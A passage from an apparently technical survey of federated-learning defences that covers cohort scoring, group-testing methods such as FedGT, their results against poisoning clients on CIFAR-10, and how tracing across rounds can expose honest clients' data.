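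Gouge tested both versions on handwritten digits with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious. Cohorts had two, four or six members, or varied in size from two to six. The attackers either reversed their updates or added random noise. In every setting, accuracy matched or came very close to that of a run without attackers. Both versions did better than an older method that excluded the members of flagged cohorts for only one round. The Bayesian version removed a larger share of the attackers in many cases, though removal was slow in some settings.

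The accuracy results can't show whether the server removed honest clients, because the experiment replaced every removed client with a new one. The thesis reports the share of attackers removed but not the number of honest clients removed. The defence also needs an initial period that the operator knows is free of attackers.

Attackers who know how the scoring works can avoid removal by attacking less often. The ten attackers described earlier attack only when they hold half of the 20 cohorts, which is about one round in ten. Even if the server flags them every time, they gain one point for every nine they lose. Their scores keep falling even though the median can't stop the damage they do when they attack.

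### Group testing

A server can also trace attackers within a single round by putting each client in several groups. The idea comes from group testing, which finds a few infected people in a large population by testing pooled samples instead of testing everyone separately.

In *MUD-PQFed* (2022), the server treats a client as malicious if every group it belongs to fails the server's checks. With two groups per client, the clients form a square grid in which each row and each column is a group. If one of 100 clients is malicious, one row and one column fail, and the attacker is where they cross. If two attackers are in different rows and columns, the failing rows and columns cross at four clients, so the server also flags two honest ones. With ten attackers placed at random, the server flags about 45 clients on average, about 35 of them honest.

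*SMTFL* (2025) spreads the tests over time instead. It gives all members of a group the same score, acknowledges that this can implicate honest clients, and suggests placing the members in different groups in later rounds to find out who was responsible.

FedGT, the system by Xhemrishi and colleagues, allows for test errors. In the main experiments, 15 clients form eight overlapping groups of four, and secure aggregation lets the server see only the group sums. The server uses 100 images of its own to measure the accuracy of each group's model, then clusters the groups by this accuracy and by similarities in their parameters. It treats the most accurate cluster as clean and the rest as contaminated. It then calculates how likely each client is to be malicious given all eight results, assuming that each test has a 5% chance of being wrong.

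One version removes every client above a certain level of suspicion. Another estimates how many attackers there are and removes that many clients, starting with the most suspicious. The server runs the tests only once, early in training. The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 photographs with five malicious clients that labelled horses as deer. Attack success is the percentage of horses that the final model classified as deer.

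| Defence | Attack success (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 78.1 |
| Approximate geometric median | 25.2 | 79.7 |
| FedGT, estimated number of attackers | 18.6 | 79.5 |
| FedGT, level of suspicion | 5.3 | 76.5 |
| Removing exactly the five attackers | 3.7 | 80.5 |

The version of FedGT based on suspicion almost stopped the attack, but overall accuracy was lower than with no defence, probably because it also removed honest clients. The loss was larger on photographs of skin lesions, where clients' data differed, with accuracy of 54.9% against five attackers, compared with 60.3% without a defence. When five attackers mislabelled every class on CIFAR-10, the geometric median did better than either version of FedGT.

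FedGT can't single out any client when every group contains an attacker, so Xhemrishi and colleagues chose the groups so that five randomly placed attackers would contaminate all eight groups at most 20% of the time. The groups overlap without revealing any single update, but clients get only the privacy of a sum over four clients, compared with 15 under full secure aggregation.

### What tracing reveals about honest clients

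Redrawing cohorts between rounds avoids the leak from regrouping the same updates within a round. But some client characteristics persist across rounds, and the server can trace those the same way it traces an attack.

In the earlier next-word model, a sum of updates reveals which words the cohort's members typed. Suppose only one of 100 clients uses a certain rare word, and uses it in every round. With fixed cohorts of five, the server can only narrow the source down to five people. With redrawn cohorts, it can compare the membership lists of the cohorts where the word appeared. After two rounds, the expected number of other clients on both lists is $99 \times (4/99)^2$, or about 0.16, so the server can usually identify the person.

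Less obvious differences take longer to trace. Suppose a client's updates always differ from the average by $d$, and honest updates have standard deviation $\sigma$. The server can average the aggregates of every cohort the client joins over $R$ rounds. The client's difference remains at $d/m$, while the random variation from its changing partners shrinks. Ignoring variation in the client's own updates, the difference stands out by

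$$\frac{d}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{R}{m-1}}$$

standard deviations. For $d = \sigma$ and cohorts of five, that is 0.5 after one round and 5 after 100. The client could be an attacker, or an honest person whose data are unlike everyone else's.
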